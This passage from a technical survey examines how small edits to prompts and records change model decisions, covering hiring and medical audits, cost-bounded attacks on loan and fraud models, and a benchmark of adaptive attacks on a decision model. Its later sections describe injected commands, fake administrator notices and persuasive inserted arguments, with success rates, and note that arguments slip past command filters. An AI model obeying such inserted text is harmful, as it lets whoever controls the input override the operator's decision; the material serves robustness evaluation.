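
The subtraction in the first formula hides the flips. In the same paper, reversing the order of the answer options in 1,700 questions to Jev changed 113 answers from right to wrong and 120 from wrong to right. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points, although nearly 14% of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

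Tran found the same pattern with confusable words such as "of" and "off". Accuracy over 1,172 questions fell by an average of 0.85 points, or about 10 questions, but about 50 answers changed on each model. If every change was from right to wrong or wrong to right, about 30 answers became wrong and about 20 became right. Doubled spaces lowered accuracy by 0.34 points and typos by 2.30, but the number of changed answers can't be calculated from either figure.

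Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a measure that does register these changes. Let $q_i$ be the share of the differently edited versions of question $i$ that a model gets right, and $p$ its overall accuracy. On a single benchmark, their brittleness score is

$$\Pi=\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)}{p(1-p)}$$

A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the numerator. In the invented example, each question has two versions, and 16 questions have $q_i = 0.5$. The numerator is 0.04 and the denominator is 0.21, so the score is 19% even though accuracy hasn't changed.

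### From FormatSpread to current models

Researchers had documented this sensitivity well before Tran's library. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, which tries many plausible layouts of the same prompt, with different separators, spacing and capitals, and reports the gap between the best and worst scores. The gap reached 76 points on some tasks, according to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). PromptRobust, also from 2023, applied attacks such as DeepWordBug and TextFooler to the instruction in the prompt instead of the text to be classified, and found lower accuracy across tasks. In 2024, Alzahrani and colleagues found that minor changes to multiple-choice tests could move a model by up to eight places on a leaderboard, a result that *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites in its study of typos.

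The gap between the best and worst layouts measures the largest effect found, not the effect of a typical edit, and trying more layouts can widen the gap but never narrow it. Su and colleagues tested 30 different characters as the separator between the worked examples in a prompt. GPT-4o scored 78.6% on the general-knowledge test MMLU with "@" and 33.0% with "?", a gap of nearly 46 points. Its average was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so "?" was an extreme case.

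Su and colleagues also found that using a larger model didn't help. On common-sense questions, the gap was 29 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 40 points for the version with 70 billion. Those models date from 2024. Romanou and colleagues tested newer ones on six multiple-choice benchmarks and got more mixed results. The figures below show how many points accuracy fell under the most harmful edit of each kind. Word-level edits include typos and stray spaces between words, and padding means quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt.

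| Model | Word-level edits | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller ones. The word-level column supports this, since larger models do at most a couple of points better, but the padding column doesn't, since padding barely affects the two commercial models. Results for the worst edit also overstate the usual harm. Typos alone lower Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%.

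These are falls in accuracy, so they can hide flips, as described above. The brittleness scores allow a rough conversion. The chance that a model answers one of two randomly chosen versions of a question correctly and the other incorrectly is $2q_i(1-q_i)$. Most of the open models scored about one half, which at 70% accuracy means that the two answers differ in correctness about 21% of the time. The commercial models scored above a quarter. At 85% accuracy, a score of exactly a quarter would mean about 6%. The commercial models look steadier by this measure, although the edits include paraphrases and deleted words as well as typos.

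Zhu and colleagues put typos in a tenth of the words, which is far more than a single edit, and averaged the results over four benchmarks. Wrong-key typos lowered the scores of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by 11 to 15 points. The large commercial models lost less, with GPT-4o dropping 8.0 points and GPT-5.4 dropping 9.3. GPT-5.4 is much newer but was no more robust to these typos than GPT-4o.

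Reasoning before answering has not solved the problem either. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 with reasoning set to high lost 14.7 points, more than any other model they tested, though its accuracy on clean text was almost the same as without reasoning. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which adds noise to the tasks of tool-using agents, likewise found reasoning models less robust in most settings. Romanou and colleagues found a small benefit from having Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning, which reduced the average fall in accuracy under three word-level edits from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

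Some of the answers marked wrong on GSM8K may be correct solutions to a problem that the typo changed. Zhu and colleagues report that damaged numbers dominated the failures there. If a typo turns 15 into 51, a model that solves the new problem correctly is still marked wrong.

### Answer parsing and sampling noise

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A program that looks for "B" may reject a reply that gives the right answer in other words. Typos can provoke this kind of reply. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, GPT-4.1 nano began several answers with "Likely a typo..." even though it was told to return only the choice.

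Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 wordings of each prompt. When they scored Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge by the probability of each option, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read Gemma-2's written answers and compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

Better scoring removed most of the swings in accuracy, but the study's human check shows that a fair number of individual answers still changed, and that accuracy stayed steady partly because these changes averaged out. People graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions under all 12 wordings, and the model answered 14% of the questions correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. Across the two models and six datasets in this check, the figure was 27%.

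The objection applies in part to Tran, who used the same benchmark and also scored by probability. Tran never changed the answer options, so a mismatch between their layout and the scoring can't explain the flips. But the most probable continuation isn't always the answer a model would write, and some of the twelve flips might disappear if the models wrote their answers out.

Sampling noise is a separate problem, and some studies control for it better than others. Zhu and colleagues had their models pick the most probable token at each step, which removes most of the noise, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once and say that their brittleness figures are therefore upper bounds. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which adds irrelevant context to questions, splits its data at random and checks whether the same questions change in both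 halves. If the changes were pure noise, the correlation between the halves would be near zero. For GPT-5.5 it was between 0.35 and 0.62 across benchmarks, so a good part of the change depends on the question.

The most direct control is to send the same prompt again. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did this with 25 models that grade text, comparing the disagreement between two identical requests with the disagreement between two wordings of the instruction. They accepted only a small fixed set of answers and counted refusals and unreadable replies separately. Rewording an instruction is a bigger change than a typo, but these are actual flip rates on recent models. On 250 statements that the models had to mark as true or false, four of them changed their verdicts this often:

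| Model | Identical prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.8% | 9.6% |

Most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's changes are noise, but without the middle column it would look nearly as sensitive to wording as Llama 3 8B. Across the models with usable results, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 points beyond noise on this task and 18.1 points when the models rated summaries from 1 to 5. Size again made no consistent difference among three Qwen3 models. On true-or-false statements, the drop beyond noise was 6.0 points at 8 billion parameters, 4.2 at 14 billion and 4.4 at 32 billion.

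Subtracting the noise can make a very noisy model look insensitive to wording, because a model that often disagrees with itself has little agreement left to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions where a model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. The noise also depends on how the request reaches the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated every true-or-false verdict when they called it directly, but only 91% when an agent program sent it the same statements in batches of fifty.

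## Changing one field of a record

Many automated decisions are about records with named fields, such as loan applications, CVs and refund requests. Changing a field can change the correct answer as well as the model's answer. *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules* (Liu, Sun and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a $60 refund request against a refundable balance of $80. The correct answer is to allow the refund if the record confirms permission, to ask for more information if the permission status is unknown, and to deny the refund if the record confirms a lack of permission.

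The decision should therefore depend on the permission status but not on the customer's name. Fields also differ in how easily the person being judged can change them. A loan applicant can get a new email address in minutes but can't get a new repayment history. Some easy-to-change fields are relevant, such as the amount the applicant asks to borrow. But if a model relies on one that merely correlates with risk, applicants can get a different decision without becoming any more likely to repay.

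### The cheapest change that flips the decision

Attacks on text usually try to keep the edited text similar to the original. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that similarity is the wrong constraint for records. There is no good answer to whether changing a payment device from an Android phone to an iPhone is "imperceptible", and a fraudster has little reason to care. They limit the attacker by cost instead. Let $x$ be the original record, $A(x)$ the set of records that the attacker could submit in its place, and $F$ the model's decision. The attacker looks for the cheapest flip:

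$$\min_{x'\in A(x)} \sum_i c_i(x_i,x'_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x')\neq F(x)$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost of changing field $i$, which is zero if the field stays the same. A single edit makes only one term of the sum positive. An attacker with a fixed budget only needs to know whether any flip costs less than the budget.

Suppose a lender uses a logistic model and approves a loan when the score is above 0. An applicant gets a score of −0.3, a repayment probability of 0.426, so the lender refuses. The lender checks income against payslips, which puts income outside $A(x)$. These are the changes the applicant can make:

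| Change | Cost | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply at 10 a.m. instead of 11 p.m. | $1 | −0.20 | refuse |
| Use a paid email address instead of a free one | $12 | 0.05 | approve |
| Pay off $500 of card debt | $500 | 0.20 | approve |

The cheapest change that flips the decision is the new email address, at $12. It leaves the applicant's finances as they were, so the lender has made an error. Paying off the debt also flips the decision, but the new decision may well be correct because the applicant now owes less. The optimisation doesn't distinguish between the two. Kireev and colleagues don't require the correct answer to stay the same, because they consider any affordable change that gets the attacker what they want to be a threat. Their success rates therefore can't be compared directly with those for edits that preserve the correct answer.

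A record with dozens of editable fields has too many combinations of edits to try them all. Kireev and colleagues use a greedy search that needs only the model's probabilities. At each step it changes the field that raises the probability most per unit of cost. In the example, changing the hour raises the probability by 0.025 for $1 and changing the email address raises it by 0.087 for $12, so the search changes the hour first. That isn't enough, so it also changes the email address and returns a two-field attack costing $13, although changing the email address alone would have been enough and cost $12. As with TextFooler, an attack can make more edits than it needs. Compared with the cheapest possible attacks, the search's median attack cost no more, but its average cost was 1.8 times as high because of a few very expensive outliers.

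One of their datasets has about 600,000 payment transactions, some of them fraudulent. The attacker could edit only the card type, the email domain and the device type. With a budget of $10, the attacker flipped 45% of the decisions that the models had originally got right, on average across three types of model. With no limit on cost, the average was 68%. These attacks changed at most three fields, but other attacks need more. *CaFA* (2025), which attacks neural networks trained on tables and requires the altered records to remain feasible, changed 15% to 30% of the fields on average, or three to six fields in a 20-field record.

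The obvious defence is to hide the editable fields from the model. What this costs depends on how much useful information they contain. Kireev and colleagues measured it on three datasets:

| Task | Accuracy, all fields | Accuracy, editable fields hidden | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Detecting payment fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting home-loan default | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

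Hiding the alterable fields has almost no effect on the performance of the Twitter bot model. For home loans, where applicants were assumed to be able to alter 28 of the 33 fields, hiding those fields leaves a model that is only slightly better than guessing.

### Changing only the name

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same test on 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of profiles for each of about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. Each model judged one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to invite the candidate to a phone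 screen.

Only the pairs with two different answers are informative. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the White name got a "yes", $c$ the number in which only the Black name did, and $N$ the total, which was 24,024 for each model. Then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{N},\qquad \text{flip rate}=\frac{b+c}{N}$$

The flip rates below follow from the published counts.

| Model | $b$ | $c$ | Gap (points) | Flip rate |
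|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |

GPT-5.4 mini has no detectable gap between the groups, yet it gave different answers for the two names in 1,775 pairs. Gemma 4 has a small but statistically clear gap in favour of Black names, and less than a third as many flips. An individual applicant's result is therefore less likely to depend on the name with Gemma 4, although GPT-5.4 mini would look fairer in an audit that reported only gaps.

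The gap shows whether one group does worse on average, and the flip rate shows how often the decision differs within a pair. As with changes in accuracy, flips in opposite directions cancel out in the gap. A model might react to particular names for reasons unrelated to race, for instance because a name is rare and splits into more tokens.

If a model's answers vary at random, the variation adds about equally to $b$ and $c$, so it inflates the flip rate but mostly cancels out of the gap. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most probable answer, and treated the results as deterministic without sending identical requests twice to check. The gaps are therefore reliable, but an unknown part of each flip rate may come from random variation.

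GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. The paper describes this as a reversal between generations and suggests that changes in training caused it. The small gaps in the later models are well supported, but a single model is weak evidence of how the 2023 generation behaved.

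In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had Jev, the open decision model Laya, and the generative models GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 CVs from 11 occupations on a scale from 0 to 100. They then added either a name or a stated attribute such as "Female" to one CV at a time, scored it again and recorded whether it dropped out of the top five for its job. They also scored the unedited CVs seven times to get a noise floor.

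The effects on Jev were small. The largest average difference between a group and its reference group was 0.37 points out of 100, and every group's average rank moved by less than 0.4 places in pools of 41 to 65 candidates. At most 8.2% of shortlisted CVs dropped off the shortlist after an edit, compared with 2.9% from noise. This maximum occurred with both male names and White names, which were the reference groups, so at least part of the effect comes from adding a name at all.

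Laya's results are easier to interpret because it gave identical scores in all seven runs, so any change must come from the edit. Adding a line with a man's name pushed 21.6% of shortlisted CVs out of the top five, and adding one with a woman's name pushed out 20.6%. The average scores for the two differed by only 0.08 points, so an audit of average scores would detect almost none of this effect.

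The generative models were much noisier, so the effects of the edits are hard to separate from variation between runs. GPT-6 Luna's shortlist changed by 29.6% between runs with no edit, and edits removed 24.5% to 50.0% of shortlisted CVs. GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlist changed by 18.3% between runs with no edit, and edits removed 3.7% to 14.8%. These two measures aren't quite comparable. A repeat run rescores every CV, while an edited CV competes against fixed scores, so a repeat run has more ways to change the shortlist. Neither model showed a significant effect on average scores or ranks, but names could still have an effect that the noise hides.

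Other audits of Jev disagree. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, cite a pre-registered audit that found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios, and a vendor's audit of Jev and Laya in which swapping pronouns changed 1% to 18% of verdicts. They attribute part of the disagreement to differences in test design. The audit that found no effect, for instance, attributed its result to a preference for the first option and to answers going to a "don't know" option. Their own test asked questions about people without giving enough information to answer them, and Jev chose "unknown" 99.5% of the time. Among the other options, Jev still gave more probability to the stereotyped ones. This would matter to a developer who removed the "unknown" option or set a threshold on the probabilities.

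The layout of the test can also affect the result more than the name does. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) used hiring, lending and medical triage profiles that differed only in the name, and the largest effect it found came from the candidate's position in the list.

### The wording of a patient's message

A patient's message is a free-text field that the patient can phrase in many ways without changing the medical facts. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited 61 questions from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit in nine ways and gave them to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model. The smaller Llama model also extracted three recommendations from each reply: whether to manage the problem at home, whether to see a clinician, and whether to order a test or similar resource.

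The study sampled each model three times and measured how often its recommendations changed between replies to the same unedited message. The figures below are the increases in that rate after an edit, in percentage points.

| Edit | Manage at home | See a clinician | Order a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dramatic wording | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| More hesitant wording | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
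| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Advice on managing at home was the most sensitive, while extra spaces had almost no effect on the other two recommendations. Many of the changes made the advice more dangerous. After the dramatic rewrites, the rate at which models wrongly switched to recommending home care was 5.9 points above the noise. Overall accuracy didn't change, so an accuracy test would have missed this increase.

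Most of these edits alter several places in the message, so they change one field but are not strictly single edits. The dramatic rewrites also made the cancer patients' messages about 15% longer. They may change the correct answer too, since a doctor might reasonably take a more vivid description of pain as a sign of worse pain.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested this by giving edited messages to doctors as well. One edit only adds the word "really" to a patient's statement that their arms sometimes hurt when they sneeze. Ten physicians took part, with three judging each version and none seeing two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority verdict on the original version.

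The study then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the edit. On these, accuracy changed as follows, averaged over two gender edits and two tone edits:

| | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' figure is weak evidence of their own stability, because the study selected cases where their majority verdict was stable. In the unselected cases, which give a fairer comparison, gender edits lowered physicians' accuracy by at most 2.4 points on any of the three questions. Averaged over the questions, the same edits lowered accuracy by 15.0 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 10.4 for Qwen2.5, but only 2.2 for Llama 3.3, which was about as stable as the physicians. Tone edits affected the physicians more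 than gender edits did, which supports the suspicion that tone carries some medical information. As the paper acknowledges, an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that two messages are equivalent, because a physician could consider one case more urgent and still give the same yes-or-no answer.

These models are also at least a generation old. The results show that rewriting a message can change a model's advice where doctors' advice stays the same, but they don't show how often this happens in current systems.

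### Edits that ought to change the answer

Liu and colleagues built WenSight-Decision-1 for e-commerce decisions, and it is much steadier in their own tests. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on six tasks, including refund reviews, the routing of support requests and checks on product claims. A prompt contains the rules, the facts of the case and lettered answer options. The model computes a score for each letter in a single pass, and the highest-scoring option is the answer.

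Rewording the input flipped the answer in 7 of 719 pairs, or 0.97%. In a second test, Liu and colleagues changed the order of the options, their identifiers or the spacing in their descriptions, and the answer flipped in 1 of 365 pairs, or 0.27%. Training probably made the model less sensitive to order, because the developers shuffled the options throughout. Liu and colleagues report that the edits in all 365 pairs changed the model's input, so the low rate can't be due to software that removed the edits before they reached the model.

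But a low flip rate alone doesn't show that a model works. A model that answers "allow" to every refund request would have 0 flips out of 719 on the paraphrase test. More realistically, a model could handle most fields properly but ignore the permission status. It would also pass the paraphrase test, but it would still allow a refund after the record changed to show that the requester had no permission.

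A test of invariance therefore needs to include edits that change the correct answer. Liu and colleagues also made such edits, including changes to the permission status, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both versions right. The model that ignores permission gets the original right and the edited version wrong, so it fails every such pair. Counting any changed answer as correct would be too lenient, because a model could switch from "allow" to "human review" when it should have denied the refund.

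The same problem affects name audits. In the hiring study, GPT-3.5 Turbo output "yes" for 91% of the applicants, which leaves little room for a name to make a difference. To distinguish a fair model from one that barely responds to the CV, an auditor could also remove a required qualification and check that the score falls. In the home-loan data, hiding every editable field made the model immune to the attacks in question but nearly useless, which is an extreme version of the same trade-off.

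WenSight-Decision-1's answers do depend on its input, since it chose the right answer in 92.9% of 1,440 held-out test cases. On action review, the task that includes refunds, it was right in 87.6% of 241 cases, so it got about 30 wrong. It therefore misapplies the rules far more often than it changes its answer when a case is reworded. A flip rate doesn't count cases where the model gives the same wrong answer to both versions.

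The flip rates are probably also lower than an outsider would find. The developers ran the paired tests themselves on development cases, and they used development results to choose the final version. The 365 pairs come from 120 original cases, of which the model got 113 right. In the final evaluation, accuracy was 96.1% on cases from the same source as much of the training data, but 77.1% on 240 synthetic cases that the developers wrote separately and kept out of training. Less familiar cases are likely to have smaller margins and therefore more flips.

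## Searching for small edits that change Jev's decisions

The developers of WenSight-Decision-1 tested it on pairs of inputs prepared in advance. An attacker can instead send an edited request and use the returned probabilities to write a better edit. JevAdvBench, Hu and colleagues' benchmark for typed decision models, tests this kind of search on Jev. Its attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions, mostly by inserting arguments and commands. Replacing words with synonyms flipped 9.1%.

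### The twelve methods

The benchmark has 862 questions from 71 scenarios and twelve methods of editing them, three in each of four groups. The linguistic methods change characters, replace words with synonyms or paraphrase a sentence. The contextual methods insert irrelevant background, a third party's opinion or a flawed argument for a wrong answer. The hijacking methods insert a command disguised as a change to the task, insert a fake notice from an administrator, or state in one option's definition that the option is the required answer. The structural methods reorder the options, reorder the evidence or add a "near-miss" option that resembles the correct one.

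Nine of the methods edit the state, three edit the options, and none edits the instructions.

Many of these are not single edits. The character and word methods may alter several places, so their success rates do not measure how often changing one letter or one word works. The contextual methods insert text in only one place, but the insert is 30 to 180 words long, often a paragraph rather than a sentence.

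### One round of the search

The language model DeepSeek Flash writes most of the edits. The search compares them using a loss, a number that rises as Jev's reply moves towards an error. Let $y$ be the reference answer, $p$ a probability Jev returns, and $s$ the position Jev returns for a Score.

| Question type | Loss | Jev is wrong when the loss is |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | $\max_{j\neq y} p_j - p_y$ | above 0 |
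| Noul, answer true (1) or false (0) | $\lvert p-y\rvert$ | 0.5 or more |
| Score, answer an exact level | $\lvert s-y\rvert$ | above 0.5 |
| Answer given as a range | distance outside the range | above 0 |

For a Choice, this is the margin with its sign reversed. Each round then has four steps:

1. DeepSeek Flash proposes up to 24 edits to the original request, under orders to keep the reference answer correct. A program discards malformed, duplicate and oversized proposals.
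2. The program sends each remaining candidate to Jev and records the loss and whether the answer is wrong.
3. It keeps the best candidate so far. A wrong answer beats a correct one, and a higher loss breaks ties.
4. If the best candidate's answer is wrong and its loss is at least 0.1 past the point of error, the search stops. Otherwise DeepSeek Flash receives the earlier candidates with their losses and writes another batch, until the query budget runs out.

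The character method works without DeepSeek Flash. It greedily changes characters, starting from the highest-ranked word it is allowed to touch.

In an invented example, a customer writes that a parcel went to the wrong house, and the question is which team should handle the message. Jev returns 0.80 for delivery, 0.14 for returns and 0.06 for billing, so the loss is 0.14 − 0.80 = −0.66. The method is flawed reasoning, and a shortened round tries four different arguments for "returns":

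| Candidate | Delivery | Returns | Billing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.07 | −0.61 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.27 | −0.34 |

Candidate 3 flips the decision, but only by 0.05, so noise might undo the flip. The search keeps it and starts a second round. If a new argument then produces scores of 0.36 for delivery and 0.55 for returns, the loss is 0.19 and the search stops.

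*JevBreak* (2026) describes another attack that needs only the returned probabilities. Its successful searches took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model.

### What counts as a successful attack

Hu and colleagues guard against chance flips by freezing the chosen candidate, then sending it and the original question to Jev three more times each. The attack succeeds if Jev answers the edited question wrong at least two of the three times. A question counts only if Jev answered the original correctly in both checks before the search and in at least two of the three later calls.

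Jev answered wrongly in four of the 2,388 later calls with unedited questions, so the noise floor is 0.17% per call. An attack counts as a success only if two of three answers are wrong. If errors were independent, noise alone would cause this about once in 115,000 attacks.

Errors aren't independent, because they cluster on questions near the decision boundary. A question that Jev answered correctly half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of passing the checks, and would then count as a successful attack half the time even if the edit did nothing. But only four of the later calls were wrong, so at most four of the roughly 800 questions can have shown this instability in those calls, and noise can't explain much of the 46.3%.

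The 0.17% also depends on the earlier checks, which removed some of the unstable questions. In the benchmark's first version, an identical re-run changed the decisions on 8 of the 812 questions (1.0%). All 17 questions whose decisions changed across seven runs were among the 82 that had already failed a stability test.

### Checking that the correct answer stayed the same

Adaptive search makes the problem of invalid edits worse. If one candidate misleads Jev and another changes what the text means, the search keeps the one with the higher loss, which may well be the one that changes the meaning. Hu and colleagues reviewed the 7,802 candidates that the searches produced and kept 5,586.

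A program checks that reordered options and evidence have changed only in order. The other candidates go through a three-stage review. In the first stage, which removed 890 candidates, DeepSeek Flash gives three verdicts on whether the edit changed the correct answer. The second stage applies stricter criteria, which accept recognisable misspellings and synonyms but flag text inserted into the passage that the question asks about. Because these criteria flag too many edits, the third stage removes a flagged candidate only if GPT-6.1, from another provider, also flags it. The last two stages removed 1,191 candidates, and a separate rule for near-miss options removed 135.

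The review lowered the overall success rate from 55.1% to 46.3%, but its effect differed greatly between methods:

| Edit | Candidates kept | ASR before review | ASR after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 73.4% | 41.2% | 24.1% |
| Synonyms | 69.5% | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| Paraphrase | 92.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Flawed argument | 69.3% | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| Near-miss option | 18.8% | 38.4% | 8.3% |

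New options often restated the correct answer, so Jev was not wrong to choose them. The synonym figures are more surprising, because they imply that roughly three quarters of the word edits that flipped Jev's decision failed the review. Without the review, Jev would have looked three times as vulnerable to synonyms as it does.

Validity also differs between attacks on the same model. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) reports that an independent check accepted 87% of the successful edits from its own attack on decision models but only 19% of those from JevOut, an earlier attack that inserts natural-sounding context.

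JevAdvBench's review is open to doubt because language models made all the judgments of meaning. DeepSeek Flash wrote most of the edits and also judged them. GPT-6.1 mainly checked proposed removals, so it could restore a valid edit marked for removal but could rarely catch an invalid one that DeepSeek Flash had accepted. Hu and colleagues compared the review with labels from a third model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 52 successful attacks. The first stage agreed with Claude's labels 75.0% of the time, but both accepted most edits, so they would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.14 for the first stage and 0.41 for the strict stage. The comparison favors the strict stage, because the same labels had been used to tune its prompt.

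The main result would hold even with a fairly high error rate. If a quarter of the accepted successes had really changed the correct answer, removing them would lower the overall ASR from 46.3% to about 39%. Hu and colleagues also give a stricter rate of 32.3%, which counts every rejected edit as a failed attack. This rate may be too strict, because the search did not look for valid edits to replace the rejected ones.

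### Small edits and inserted arguments

These are the results on Jev after the review. The last column is the median number of queries in a successful search.

| Edit | ASR | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 2.4% | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 8.0% | 18 |
| Near-miss option | 8.3% | 8 |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 109 |
| Claim in an option's definition | 21.1% | 20 |
| Characters | 24.1% | 578 |
| Third party's opinion | 57.5% | 24 |
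| Irrelevant background | 67.4% | 24 |
| Evidence order | 72.0% | 107 |
| Flawed argument | 77.2% | 24 |
| Fake administrator notice | 86.1% | 24 |
| Command to change the task | 92.0% | 24 |

The overall 46.3% pools all these attacks, so it depends on the mix of methods and is a poor guide to any one of them. The three linguistic methods together flipped 13.4% of decisions, and the three contextual ones flipped 67.5%. Because several methods were tried on each question, at least one succeeded on 91.5% of the questions that Jev had answered correctly.

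By changing a single word, SP-Attack flipped 83% to 94% of correct decisions by the BERT classifiers it targeted. Synonym swaps flip Jev's decisions much less often, but this comparison makes Jev look more robust than it is, because SP-Attack used gradients to choose its words and wasn't limited to synonyms.

Character edits did better than synonyms but needed several hundred queries, and part of their advantage may come from the longer search. Their success rate was highest on Score questions, at 36.7%, compared with 20.2% to 23.1% on the other two types. A Score can become wrong without a large change in meaning, since moving the average by just over half a level is enough.

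The 72.0% for reordered evidence is striking because reordering doesn't change the facts, but it comes from only 25 questions that require combining several facts, and its 95% confidence interval is 33% to 100%.

In one support question, small edits don't change Jev's answer, but an appended argument does. A customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and Jev has to choose what a direct answer must provide. It picks "limit" with confidence 1.00, and does the same after a synonym replacement, a paraphrase, or a character edit that only adds a space at the start. An appended argument that the number of cards depends on the account balance switches the answer to "balance" with confidence 0.96 to 0.97.

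The argument contains no command, so a filter that looks for instructions in the state would probably let it through. Only 17 of the 536 flawed arguments tested on Jev contained typical command phrases, and the other 519 flipped 77.6% of decisions.

A persuasive argument is less certain than a typo to leave the correct answer unchanged. The argument may contain misleading claims, and a careful reader of a support ticket normally treats the customer's statements as evidence. The review rejected 57% of the "irrelevant" background passages, often because they introduced relevant facts.

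### One proposal against a full search

To see how much the search contributes, Hu and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash's first proposal for each of 465 combinations of question and method. These first proposals flipped 13.1% of decisions, while the full searches flipped 43.2%.

Searches that ended within 24 queries, or about one round, account for 29.0%. First-round candidates can't benefit from feedback, so about half of the gain probably comes from trying more edits and keeping the best. Later rounds add both more candidates and feedback, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

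More attempts help less than they would if every proposal had an independent 13.1% chance of success. In that case, at least one of 24 proposals would succeed about 97% of the time. The actual figure is 29.0%, which suggests that decisions flip easily on some questions and under almost none of the generator's edits on others, as expected if margins differ widely.

Single proposed linguistic edits succeeded 0.8% of the time, so an ordinary typo or synonym is very unlikely to change a correct decision by Jev. The higher rates apply when someone searches for an edit that works. Commands succeeded about a quarter of the time without any search.

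*FlipJev* (2026) notes that the first version of JevAdvBench, which tested single fixed edits, gives similar evidence. Changing words or spacing at 30% to 60% of the word positions in a question's text flipped 8 of 812 decisions, no more than the identical re-run did. A fixed note with a third party's opinion flipped 12.1%, while opinions found by search in the current version flipped 57.5%. The questions and wording differ between versions, but the gap is large. *JevOut* (2026) found a comparable difference on 508 of its own questions, where one attempt at adding context flipped 16.9% of Jev's decisions and an optimised search flipped 61.4%.

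### Where the reference answers come from

Most of the reference answers are Jev's own. In the first version, 669 of 812 came from Jev's repeated answers to the unedited questions, and people had reviewed the other 143. Jev's roughly 18 errors in that version were all on reviewed questions, because its own answers were the reference for the rest.

For the current version, three language-model agents labelled all 862 questions without seeing Jev's answer or the existing label. Their labels conflicted with seven of the model-derived labels, and Hu and colleagues corrected five of those seven. The low number of conflicts is reassuring, although language models may share some of Jev's mistakes.

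The circularity affects the reported accuracy of 92.9% more than the attack success rate. A successful attack on a question with a model-derived label still shows that an edit moved Jev away from an answer it had given consistently. The success would be false only if the original answer was wrong and the edit corrected it. Choosing questions with stable answers probably lowers the success rate, because those answers tend to have large margins. More decisions could flip in a service with many borderline cases.

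### The same edits on open models

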